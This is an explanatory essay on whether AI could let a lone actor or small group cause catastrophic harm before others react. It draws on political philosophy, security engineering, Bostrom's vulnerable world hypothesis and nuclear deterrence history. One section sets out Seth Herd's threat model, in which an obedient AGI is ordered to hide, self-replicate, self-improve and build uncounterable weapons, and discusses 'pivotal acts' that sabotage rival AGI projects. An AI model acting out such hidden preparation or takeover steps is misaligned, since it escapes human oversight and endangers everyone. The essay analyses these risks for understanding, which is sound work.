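# Could AI let one person cause mass harm before anyone can react?

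## How societies rely on being able to react

Reaction-based safety is protection that depends on other people noticing harm and responding before it becomes catastrophic. Most societies rely on it for most of the dangers that people pose to one another. They let almost any adult buy a car, a kitchen knife or a can of petrol, and leave neighbours, police, doctors and courts to deal with the few who use them to hurt somebody. Some harm always occurs, because a response can only begin once something has gone wrong, but the arrangement works as long as the harm stays small until the response arrives.

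Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) worry that it could upset this arrangement by helping an individual or a small group do catastrophic harm before anyone can respond effectively. Judging that worry requires some understanding of what the ability to react does for a society in ordinary times, a subject philosophers wrote about long before computers existed.

### Why no one can overpower everyone else

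In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people are by nature so nearly equal that even the weakest can kill the strongest, either by "secret machination", meaning plotting unseen, or by joining forces with others who face the same danger. He expected people to band together against anyone who held something worth taking, and added that a successful invader would then face the same danger from others. Communities also defend themselves by joining forces, but an attacker can get round that defence by acting in secret, since people don't join forces against a danger they haven't noticed.

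Three centuries later the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart built an account of law on a similar observation. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, he wrote that no individual is so much more powerful than the rest that he can subdue them without help "for more than a short period", since even the strongest has to sleep. Hart called this "approximate equality", and he thought it showed, more than any other fact, why people need rules of mutual restraint. Punishment depends on it too. If a few offenders were stronger than everyone who supports the law, attempts to punish them would fail, and the weak would have to submit to a strong man on the best terms they could get.

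Hart acknowledged that some people could have been immensely stronger than their neighbours and better able to do without rest, with much to gain from aggression and little from compromise. He saw a similar situation among states, whose differences in strength had made organised sanctions impossible for centuries. He left open whether atomic weapons would even the balance once they were available to all states.

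Hart's argument depends heavily on the words "short period". He grants that one person may dominate others for a while, but his argument works only if the others are still alive when the strong man falls asleep. They probably will be if he has only his fists or a sword, but his need to sleep at night would not help them if he could kill most of them in an afternoon.

Hart also noted that rules against violence would be unnecessary among angels and impossible among devils "reckless of the cost to themselves", and that people are neither. He was describing human nature in general, but every large society contains a few people who, like his devils, would destroy without regard to their own survival. Societies can withstand them because they are about as weak as everybody else.

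Bill Hibbard's short conference abstract, *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, applies the idea of rough equality to AI. He observed that natural human intelligence varies within a narrow range; anyone who speaks English, for example, can learn French. He expected AI and human enhancement to end this through a feedback loop in which wealth buys a larger artificial brain, which then earns more wealth. Hibbard gives no evidence for this loop, and he feared the rich and powerful. A lone attacker with a cheap tool is a different problem, because even if everyone owned the same tool and people remained as evenly matched as Hart supposed, the others might combine too late to stop the first person to use it.

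### Security after the fact and before it

Hobbes and Hart explain how a group can overpower an offender. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2013) considers when the group can wait for the offence before acting. In *Our Security Models Will Never Work*, a column for *Wired*, he wrote that traditional security works largely "after the fact". Governments mostly leave dangerous objects alone and punish the people who do harm with them. This works only as long as society can tolerate the damage. For example, a country can let people own baseball bats and arrest those who swing them in a riot, but only if it can put up with the occasional riot.

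When an attack would do too much damage to deal with afterward, governments try to prevent it. Schneier divided preventive measures into general surveillance, which aims to find people before they act, and interdiction, which keeps particular technologies out of their hands. Both are already in use. Governments restrict explosives, biological agents and whole classes of munitions, and they require training before anyone may fly an aircraft. Schneier thought that such measures stop amateurs better than professionals. He also expected amateurs to become able to do what only professionals can do now, as work that takes a doctoral student today becomes a school science project.

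In 2013, he argued that attackers tend to benefit from a new technology before defenders do, because they move faster and ignore laws and bureaucracy, but that they could not do enough damage to bring down the society around them. He worried that technology keeps raising the damage a single attacker can do. Once one member of a group can destroy the whole group, deterring nearly everybody is not enough, and the risk grows with the size of the group. If each person who has the means has an independent one-in-a-million chance of using it, the chance that at least one person does so is about 63 per cent among a million such people and over 99 per cent among five million.

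Those numbers are only an illustration, and Schneier offered no measurements to support his argument about the trend. He also gave no date by which a hobbyist could do damage on that scale. But his condition does not depend on the forecast.

### Interrupting an attack and punishing it

Being able to react lets societies stop an attack while it is under way (interruption) and prevent attacks by threatening to punish the attacker afterwards (deterrence by punishment).

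In the *Second Treatise of Government*, John Locke distinguished between stopping an attack and seeking a remedy afterward. He held that a man may kill a thief who attacks him to take his horse, but must leave the matter to the law if the thief has already stolen everything he owns and gone. The smaller theft can justify killing because the victim has no time to appeal to a judge during the attack, and a lost life cannot be restored. Once the force is over, a court can address the past injury and try to prevent the next one. This remedy assumes that a victim, or at least a court, remains to seek it. That is a safe assumption for an ordinary crime, but a large enough attack might leave neither.

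Interrupting an attack requires speed but little information. Police can stop a gunman without knowing his name, and engineers can often shut down a malicious program without learning who wrote it. Punishment can come years later, but it requires attribution, which means establishing who carried out the attack, and it only deters attackers who mind the penalty. Someone who is willing to die, or who is confident that investigators will never identify him, has no reason to fear prison, but police can still stop him if they arrive in time.

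Societies cannot stop an attacker who acts fast enough, and if that attacker is also anonymous or ready to die, they cannot rely on the threat of punishment either. Nuclear-armed states face the first of these problems, because they cannot count on stopping a missile attack. They therefore rely on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after being attacked. That threat is meant for governments, which usually want to survive and can be found.

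Societies also rely on deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. Hobbes pointed out that people lock their doors at night, and even the chests inside their houses, although they know that armed officers will avenge any injury. A sound lock discourages even a thief who does not care about prison, because he still wants to get the goods. A fast response works the same way. A robber who expects the police within two minutes may see no point in starting. If the response becomes too slow to interrupt attacks, a society will therefore also suffer some attacks that a faster response would have deterred.

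### The constraint in symbols

A little notation helps to keep these points apart. It is only an aid to exposition, since nobody can look up the quantities for a real society. Let R be the reaction time, from the start of an attack to an effective response:

R = detection time + decision time + action time

Detection time runs until somebody recognises that an attack is happening. Decision time covers working out what it is and choosing what to do. Action time is what it takes to carry the choice out. Let D(t) be the damage that the attack has done by time t, and let L be the largest loss that the society can absorb. Reaction-based safety then requires that

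D(R) < L

D has to include damage that is already certain but not yet visible. If a poison takes a week to kill, an antidote that arrives on the second day may be too late for people who still feel well.

Security engineers make a similar comparison for single buildings. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, teaches that a protection system must detect and respond to an intruder in less time than the intruder needs to finish the job. Winn Schwartau, a security writer, gives the example of a jewellery shop robbery. The police spend 20 seconds analysing the alarm call and another 20 calling a car, which then takes between one and four minutes to arrive. The robbers assume that this response will take two minutes in all. If detection takes one second and the shop window doesn't delay them, they have 121 seconds to rob the shop. A window that took longer than that to break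 would stop the robbery.

Sandia's engineers list four ways to improve the odds of stopping an intruder: detecting the intruder earlier, making the intruder's task take longer, assessing the alarm faster, and responding faster. Making the task take longer slows the growth of D, and the other three shorten R. None of them changes L, because the loss of whatever the building protects is all or nothing. A society, by contrast, can lose something to an attack, even a great deal, and carry on.

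That is why the constraint concerns only catastrophic harm. Individuals already kill before anyone can react. A murder may take only a few seconds, and attackers with guns, bombs and vehicles have killed many people before the police arrived. Reaction came too late for the victims, but D(R) stayed far below L and the society continued. The case for alarm therefore requires evidence that D(R) could approach L. Evidence that AI could help somebody commit a murder faster than the police can respond would establish very little.

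### Four ways the constraint can fail

The most direct way for a response to fail is for the damage to happen faster. How the damage grows matters as well as how large it is. Two invented cases show why harm that spreads by itself worries people more than harm an attacker must inflict one act at a time. An attacker who kills one person a minute has killed ten people after ten minutes and twenty after twenty. A harm that begins with one victim and doubles every minute has reached 1,024 people after ten minutes and more than a million after twenty. Responding after twenty minutes instead of ten therefore doubles the toll in the first case and multiplies it by about a thousand in the second.

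Slower detection lengthens the response time, R, without changing the damage curve. What Hobbes called "secret machination" delays detection in this way, as does any harm whose symptoms appear long after its cause. Strong later defences do not make up for slow detection. A thick vault door delays a burglar, but that delay doesn't help the guards if no alarm has gone off.

Both deciding and acting can slow a response. Officials may see an attack at once and still lose days arguing about what it is or finding out who has the authority to act. Or they may decide quickly and then have to wait for equipment that nobody has built. The research group AI Impacts, in its *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024), compares the problem to a car's stopping distance, since perfect brakes do not help a driver who has no time to press the pedal. ("X-risk" is short for existential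 risk, here the risk of humanity's destruction.) The group's argument is about the pace of events in general rather than lone attackers, but it also rests on the idea that people normally stay safe by noticing problems and responding before they grow large.

Lower tolerance means a fall in L. An attack no bigger or faster than earlier ones can become catastrophic if hospitals have no spare beds, or if the failure of one network also cuts off power and water. L is the hardest of these quantities to pin down because "tolerate" can mean either "put up with" or "survive", and a public may refuse to put up with harm that it could easily survive. Schneier's baseball bats concern what people will put up with, while his fear of a destroyed society concerns survival, which has a much higher threshold. He thought that people underestimate how much harm a society can survive. He noted that New Orleans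 came through Hurricane Katrina, and that more Americans die on the roads each month than died in the attacks of 11 September 2001. He therefore recommended resilience, meaning systems that can survive a devastating attack, which raises L. He doubted that resilience would do more than gain time, since the damage an attacker could do would keep growing.

Changes in these quantities can also offset one another. If an attack does its damage twice as fast and defenders halve their reaction time, D(R) stays the same. AI Impacts lists a similar objection to its own argument, that AI will probably speed up the detection of risks and the response to them, as well as the arrival of new ones. The objection is serious, but it applies to some parts of R more than others. Software can shorten the time it takes to spot an attack and perhaps the time to choose a response. It does less to speed up the manufacturing,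 transport and manual work that a response requires.

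## The argument that AI could let one actor strike before others respond

The fear that technology will let a few people do catastrophic harm is older than today's AI systems. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, described it in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He wrote that building nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had usually required large-scale activity. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to require neither large facilities nor rare materials, so individuals and small groups could cause new kinds of accidents and abuses. Joy called this a "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable AI systems, used part of that phrase as a heading in *The Adolescence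 of Technology* (2026) when discussing what AI might let people do.

### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

Between those two essays, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what might happen if mass destruction became easy, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long. He would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing, and physicists abroad would eventually have discovered the method themselves. If a government had banned glass, pieces of it would still have been scattered everywhere. Bostrom expects that people would then have destroyed many cities, some out of hatred or for ransom and some just to see what would happen. In reality, a bomb requires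 several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and Bostrom attributes this to luck.

He calls a technology like the imaginary bomb a Type-1 vulnerability. It is so destructive and so easy to use that a few people make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, as long as the world stays in the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few actors, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.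 An attack that killed ten million people would fall far short of that death toll.

The more a technology destroys with each use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a biological agent that killed billions from a single release, he would expect civilisation to last only a few years. One group could devastate civilisation by releasing the biological agent once, whereas easily made nuclear bombs would do so only if hundreds of separate attackers used them. People would therefore have time to respond after the first nuclear explosion, though they might not find a response that worked.

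Bostrom regards it as an open question whether any such technology lies ahead, and thinks only that nobody should be confident that none does. He separately discusses the danger of a "safe first strike", where destruction stays difficult but powerful states have a reason to attack first.

### The argument in four premises

Applied to AI, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will give many people the means to do catastrophic harm.
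2. At least one of those people will try.
3. The attack will do catastrophic damage before anyone can respond effectively.
4. Defenders' own use of AI will not prevent this.

If all four premises are true, somebody will eventually do catastrophic harm before others respond, unless societies change something first. The conclusion can be much less likely than any single premise. Someone who gave the first premise a 70 per cent chance, and each later one a 70 per cent chance if those before it hold, would give the conclusion about a 24 per cent chance, which is still alarming for a catastrophe.

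### Would AI give many people the means?

AI can give many people access to a catastrophic method only if such a method exists. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), calls simple, easily executed and immensely destructive methods "recipes for ruin". He does not consider the lack of accidental examples convincing evidence that none exist, because accidents produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a person who understands the science can search for the dangerous ones.

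He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium grains, each under a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, and the inhabitants would think the idea of a planetary blaze absurd until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. After that, anyone with a little oxygen and a strong spark could start one. The example shows that a recipe for ruin can stay hidden for a long time, but it gives no reason to think that Earth has one. In biology, though, the hazard is known to exist, since natural diseases have already killed tens of millions of people.

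Amodei worries about who can use such things. He defines "powerful AI" as a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and can work by itself on tasks that take days or weeks. In January 2026 he thought it might be only a year or two away, though possibly much further. He argues that someone capable of releasing a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a promising career, and so has a lot to lose and little desire to kill. A disturbed loner may want to kill but lacks the skill. Amodei fears that AI will break this link between ability and restraint by guiding an average person through a difficult process over weeks or months, much as technical support guides a customer through a repair.

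To take invented numbers, suppose that in a country of 100 million people, one person in 100,000 wants to commit mass murder and one in 1,000 has the skill to do it by some difficult method. Then 1,000 people have the motive. If skill is as common among them as among everyone else, only one of them has it, and if Amodei is right that murderous people tend to be less skilled, perhaps none does. If AI supplies the skill to anyone who asks, all 1,000 have it.

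Skill is only part of what an attacker needs. The powerful AI Amodei describes has no body, and he accepts that the physical world may slow it down. It could tell someone how to obtain and handle a material, but the person would still have to do it. Developers can also train their systems to refuse and block dangerous answers, but they lose that control over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

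If technology were steadily increasing the damage individuals can do, the record of past attacks should show it. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a response to Bostrom's paper that predates its journal publication, wrote that he had yet to see a data series with such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking or financial crashes. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who had claimed in 2012 that one person alone could kill no more people than someone living 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. Sandberg had compared the theoretical lethality of weapons. The heaviest were vastly more lethal, but a nuclear weapon was about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed big support teams.

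The flat trend counts against anyone who thinks that individuals have been growing steadily more dangerous, including Schneier. It is weaker evidence against the claim about AI, which is that a new technology will remove what kept the trend flat. If individuals have lacked the heaviest weapons because these require a team, AI might weaken that barrier, since the powerful AI Amodei describes could run as millions of copies, working separately or together. Someone who rented a few copies to research, plan and order supplies would have much of a team's help without recruiting anyone. He also would not have to worry that one of them would go to the police, unless the developer had built in some kind of monitoring. Amodei makes a similar point about dictators, who have so far been held back by their need for human subordinates. But AI copies cannot do a team's physical work, and past data cannot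 show how large an obstacle that would be.

### Would anybody try?

Bostrom expects that if a means of mass destruction were easy to use, somebody would use it, because people vary so much. He assumes that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to, whether from ideology, revenge, delusion or curiosity. Schneier worried about large groups for the same reason. A formula can extend this reasoning to attempts that fail.

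Let N be the number of people who have the means, p the chance that any one of them makes an attempt in a given year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The chance that a particular person does not carry out a successful attack that year is 1 − ps. If people act independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − ps)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Nps)

If each of a million people has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, and every attempt succeeds, P is again about 63 per cent. P is below 100 per cent because, although the average is one attack a year, some years have two or three and others have none. The next table keeps p at one in a million and varies the number of people and the chance of success.

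| People with the means | Every attempt succeeds | 1 in 10 succeeds | 1 in 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |

A tenfold increase in the number of people cancels out a tenfold fall in the success rate. If defenders made 99 attempts in 100 fail, the means could spread to a hundred times as many people before the yearly risk returned to its earlier level. A risk of 1 per cent a year also accumulates to about 10 per cent over a decade and 63 per cent over a century. These calculations depend on the value of p, which nobody has measured for a weapon that ordinary people have never had.

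People also don't act independently. Bostrom himself expects the first attack to give other people the idea. Suppose nobody makes an attempt in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth year a new ideology or a widely publicised attack raises each person's chance to ten in a million. With a million people, attempts still average one a year. But they now come in clusters, so the chance of at least one in a random year drops from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent, while the chance of ten or more in the same year rises from about one in nine million to about 5 per cent. Clustering lowers the risk if a single attack can devastate civilisation, but raises it if devastation takes many attacks, as with easy nuclear bombs, or if emergency services can cope with only one at a time.

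Many attempts can also succeed around the same time. A million people who rely on the same AI system may all fail because of the same error in its instructions, and an improved version could then fix that error for all of them.

The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that the people AI would help most may not want help with a biological attack. Such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and does not fit the military fantasies that many violent people have. It might also take months, which is more patience than most disturbed people have. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection" because motives change and ideological terrorists, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, have shown plenty of patience. He still thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible. He worries about the total risk over millions of people and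 several years, because he thinks p is small and N is large.

Politics may also change p. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković warned against treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people. He suggested that totalitarian regimes and ideologies produce a significant part of it, and that limiting them would shrink it. This remains a conjecture, since his main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. But he is surely right that people's experiences affect whether they are willing to destroy civilisation, so the number who are willing can rise or fall.

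### Would the damage come before the response?

The powerful AI that Amodei describes would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 50 times, it would finish a year of planning in about a week. Faster planning does not by itself make an attack faster once it has begun. A cyberattack may go faster, because it consists of work on computers, but a disease spreads at a pace that depends on biology and human contact, no matter who designed it or how quickly.

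Secrecy matters at least as much. An attacker who prepares unobserved for six months may still leave defenders only hours or days to react. People who plot together have to communicate, and any of them may tell an outsider. A single person using an AI system on a private computer might leave fewer traces, at least until they needed physical supplies.

Amodei considers biology the most dangerous area partly because of this difference in timing. Pathogens spread on their own, while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across whole populations. He expects much of the damage to happen before they can do this, unless they act extraordinarily fast. He worries less about cyberattacks because they are much less likely to kill people and he sees some hope that defenders could keep up.

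Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), described a more speculative danger, in which the hidden preparation consists of AI improving itself. He assumes that developers have already solved a problem that many researchers consider very hard: they have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and it reliably obeys its owner. He thinks that disaster could follow anyway:

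1. The first AGIs take orders. The people in charge of building them like power and prefer their own values to everybody else's, and Herd thinks that an obedient system is also easier to build than one that pursues the good of all.
2. Nobody stops others from building their own. A "pivotal act", meaning a decisive step that prevents any more AGIs, would probably require sabotage followed by elaborate monitoring. It could fail or start a nuclear war, and the first owners may not dare to attempt it.
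3. AGI spreads to more and more owners. The systems become capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each generation speeds up the next.
4. One owner orders an AGI to hide, set up self-replicating factories, use them to become more intelligent, and develop weapons that nobody else can counter.
5. The first owner to attack probably wins, which gives every other owner a reason to go first.

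Herd compares the last step to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which each player does better by betraying the others, whatever they do, but everyone does worse if all betray than if none do. He points out that the world has so far survived a similar standoff among nuclear-armed states, but there are only nine of them. If each owner of an AGI had an independent 1 per cent chance of giving the order in any year, the yearly risk that at least one would do so would be about 9 per cent with nine owners and about 63 per cent with a hundred.

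The claim that the first to attack probably wins depends on what everyone else does while the attacker prepares. Suppose the attacker starts with a thousandth of everyone else's combined resources. If the attacker's resources keep doubling while theirs stay the same, the attacker catches up after ten doublings. If theirs double just as often, the attacker never catches up, however long it hides. Herd's conclusion therefore requires either that the other owners hold back or that the attacker finds a weapon that greater resources don't help defend against.

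Eli Tyre, whom Herd quotes, gives two requirements for such a weapon. First, it must either be offence-dominant, meaning that attacking is much easier than defending, or let the more intelligent side win even against an opponent with far more resources. Second, someone must be able to develop and deploy it cheaply or quietly. Nuclear weapons meet only the first requirement. No one can reliably defend against them, but they are expensive and hard to make in secret, which has allowed governments to keep most countries from acquiring them. A ban on an equally destructive weapon that was cheap or easy to hide would be very hard to enforce.

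Tyre thinks these conditions will probably hold because the attacker chooses the weapon and needs to find only one method that meets them, while defenders have to be safe against every method. This is a real advantage, but one weapon that favours attack does not always decide a conflict. Germany lost the First World War even though its submarines sank thousands of Allied ships.

A commenter on Herd's essay thought that its argument undermined itself. If the first attack wins, a well-meaning owner could also strike first and then keep anyone else from building a dangerous system. If that wouldn't work, a malicious owner couldn't hold off future rivals either, and so wouldn't really have won. Herd agreed that the same capabilities would serve both purposes, but replied that more ethical people are more reluctant to commit or risk mass destruction, so the owner with the fewest scruples is likely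 to act first. After further discussion, however, he decided that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before AGI spread, even at considerable risk.

Herd's reply is a guess about character, and he offers no evidence beyond its plausibility. But the reader's objection applies only to an attacker who wants to control what happens afterwards. Someone in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual wants only to destroy and does not care what others build later. A protector has the harder job of stopping every rival while leaving the world intact. Planning to do so may also be harmful in itself. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, another essay from the same community, argues that the case for forcibly shutting down other AGI projects is flawed and that the idea damages the institutions that adopt it.

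### Would defenders' own AI prevent it?

Defenders will have AI too, and governments and large companies will have far more of it than any lone attacker. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts, which is roughly what AI would let them do.

One of their models concerns "zero days", which are software flaws that the makers and users of a program don't know about. An attacker acquires one by finding a flaw that the defenders have missed. Suppose that a program has V flaws, that the attacker finds a of them and the defenders find d, and that what one side finds has no bearing on what the other finds. The attacker can then expect to acquire this many zero days:

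a × (V − d) / V

If there are ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days. That number rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten. More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Eventually it helps the defenders, because they miss few flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also found it in a model of ground invasions, in which an attacker can break through a thinly held front but not a densely held one.

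The same formula can describe a lone attacker facing much stronger defenders. If the defenders find five of the ten flaws and the attacker searches only a tenth as hard, the attacker can expect to find 0.25 zero days instead of 2.5. The defenders' greater effort makes the attacker much less likely to succeed, but they can rule out an attack this way only if they find every flaw.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that together produce this pattern. An attack must fail wherever the defender has full coverage, and defenders who invest enough must be able to get full coverage everywhere. Until they do, the attacker must be able to exploit the gaps. Finally, the attack as a whole must have a real chance of success if it gets through at one point, and must fail if it is stopped at every point.

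Missile defence probably does not meet the full-coverage condition, since interceptors would get in one another's way long before they filled the sky. If a defender fires two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, 4 per cent of the missiles get through. That is 4 missiles out of 100 but 40 out of 1,000, so larger arsenals on both sides favour the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defenders might eventually be able to saturate the air against drone swarms, though they were far from certain.

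They left attacks with pathogens and various forms of terrorism to future work. Full coverage looks especially difficult in biology, because a defender who can design proteins very well may still be unable to design a cure. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-predicting model that cannot easily find a remedy for a toxic agent developed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that biology currently favours offence and that AI may increase that advantage, but it treats the wider question of how to shift the balance as open.

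The outlook for software is better but uneven. A large technology company can use AI to find flaws in its own products, and its customers benefit when it fixes them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that many of those customers also run homemade software and unusual systems, which they must protect at their own expense. Defenders as a group could therefore reach the stage where more effort favours them, while a hospital or water company with old equipment remains exposed.

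Garfinkel and Dafoe also leave out time. They model a conflict as a single round and deliberately set aside the advantage of moving first. But defenders who would eventually find every flaw can still be attacked before they finish, so even if AI favours defence in the end, there may be a dangerous period before it does.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) includes the speed of the response. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits first and the other then chooses its best reply, as an attacker can after studying a defence. When attacks cost very little, the defender in this model does best by spending nothing extra on discovering flaws and putting all the additional money into a faster response. Compared with a defender who could improve only discovery, this cuts the expected time a system is compromised from 0.79 to 0.30 in the model's units, and the defender's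 total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. These figures depend on parameters that the modellers chose, so they are no guide to real budgets, but they suggest that defenders with better AI could still be spending on the wrong thing.

The phrase "offence-defence balance" can mislead. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings people give it, including the cost of an attack, its difficulty and the damage it does, and questions how useful it is to ask which side the balance favours. For the danger from a single actor, the worst result matters more than the average, because defenders could stop nearly every attack while spending less than the attackers and still suffer catastrophic harm from one they missed.

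### Reasoning from extreme cases

Hanson's other doubts concern how to respond to such an argument. He fears that policies designed around very unlikely extremes will turn out badly, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. He also thinks it may be very hard to weigh the extreme scenarios that favor much stronger government against those that count against it. Bostrom's paper says almost nothing about the possible harms of stronger policing and global governance, partly because he considers them well known. Hanson replied that anyone looking for new benefits of governance should look just as hard for new dangers. He also thought that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially poorly, citing policymakers' reaction to alarming predictions about nanotechnology.

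For most of his life, Nielsen assumed that scientists should pursue basic research aggressively, with restrictions only on obviously harmful uses. Bostrom's hypothesis has made him doubt that this rule can hold forever. He does not know what should replace it, but he wants to keep most of the benefits of science and of liberal institutions.

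## How nuclear deterrence works without stopping the first blow

The leaders of nuclear-armed states can already cause catastrophic harm before anyone else could intervene. Long-range missiles fired from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service, and missiles from submarines near the coast might take only half as long. Yet no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Because governments could no longer interrupt an attack, they tried to make sure they could always retaliate.

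### Who can order a launch

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. He may ask for advice, but he does not need anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, is outside the chain of command but helps confirm that the order is genuine and that the president understands what it would do.

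*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists report, uses Peter Feaver's distinction between the military waking up the president and the president waking up the military. The military would wake him if satellites detected the heat of missile launches. Officers would describe the attack to him in an emergency conference. He would choose from a book of prepared war plans, which an aide carries in a briefcase, and prove his identity with codes from a card. The Pentagon and Strategic Command would then send the order to the crews. The crews could launch before the incoming missiles landed only if all these steps were finished in time, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

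A president can order a nuclear strike when no enemy missiles are on their way. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and the only legal barrier to a first strike is the law of armed conflict, which requires attacks to be necessary and proportionate and to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Officers have to obey only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to refusal. A president therefore cannot destroy a country alone, but the people he needs work in a system that former CIA director Michael Hayden described as "not designed to debate the decision".

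The president's monopoly began partly as a limit on the military. Harry Truman did not issue the order to bomb Hiroshima, which his secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved. He took control of any further use in August 1945, and Knight-Boyle thinks his earlier exclusion was probably a major reason. In the 1950s Dwight Eisenhower gave some of that control back to the military. The United States had slow communications and almost no early warning, so he let certain commanders use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they had no time, or no way, to reach him. Between 1957 and 1968, standing orders also called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack.

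These orders shortened the reaction time by letting more people start a nuclear war. John F. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him in 1961 that a subordinate who could not reach him might start one on his own initiative. Lyndon Johnson cut the orders back in 1968, and his successors gradually withdrew the remaining authority. The last known delegation ended in 1992, but until 1997 submarine crews who had lost contact with the government still had the technical ability to launch.

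### Being able to strike second

"To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," Albert Wohlstetter (1958) wrote in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. A country might own many bombs, he argued, and lose them all in a surprise attack. He thought the many politicians and writers who believed by the late 1950s that nuclear war had become very unlikely, simply because both superpowers had the bomb, were far too confident.

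The journalist Richard Rovere claimed that a Russian attack would be folly even if the Russians had 10,000 warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that those bombs would probably never reach Russia. Even if the Americans kept the bombers at ten separate places in very strong shelters, each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving.

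He listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

1. It must operate in peacetime at an affordable cost, and without dangerous accidents or false alarms.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Its leaders must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through.
4. Its weapons must have enough fuel to reach enemy territory.
5. They must get past the enemy's fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.
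6. They must destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation.

Retaliation has to clear every one of these hurdles. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and loses half of those it has left at each of the last five. Only about three would destroy their targets, and none would if the order to retaliate never got through.

No weapon in development met every requirement easily. Submarines were good at surviving an attack but hard to reach with orders. Small missiles were easier to hide or move but could carry fewer decoys to confuse enemy defences. Buying more bombers would not solve the problem, because an unprotected squadron that might cost half a billion dollars over five years could be destroyed by a single missile costing about $16 million. Wohlstetter calculated that, even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the defender would lose at least ten dollars for every dollar the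 attacker spent.

He also doubted that the prospect of huge losses would always restrain a government. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered well. If Soviet leaders expected to lose fewer people in a nuclear war, and feared that waiting would lead to defeat elsewhere or an American attack, they might reasonably see a surprise attack as the smaller risk. He concluded that deterrence depends on how the risks of attacking compare with the risks of holding back.

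### The fear of a surprise attack

Holding back is most dangerous when each side could destroy the other's retaliatory force with an opening blow. Wohlstetter compared this to a gun duel in a Western, in which shooting first offers the only reasonable hope of survival. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Two governments may both prefer peace, but each worries that the other will attack. Each also knows the other is worried, which gives it another reason to expect an attack. Promises do little to help, because a government preparing a surprise attack would make the same promises.

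This fear is less dangerous when a country's retaliatory force can survive an attack. The country has less reason to strike first, and its rival knows that. The country can also wait to find out whether a warning is real.

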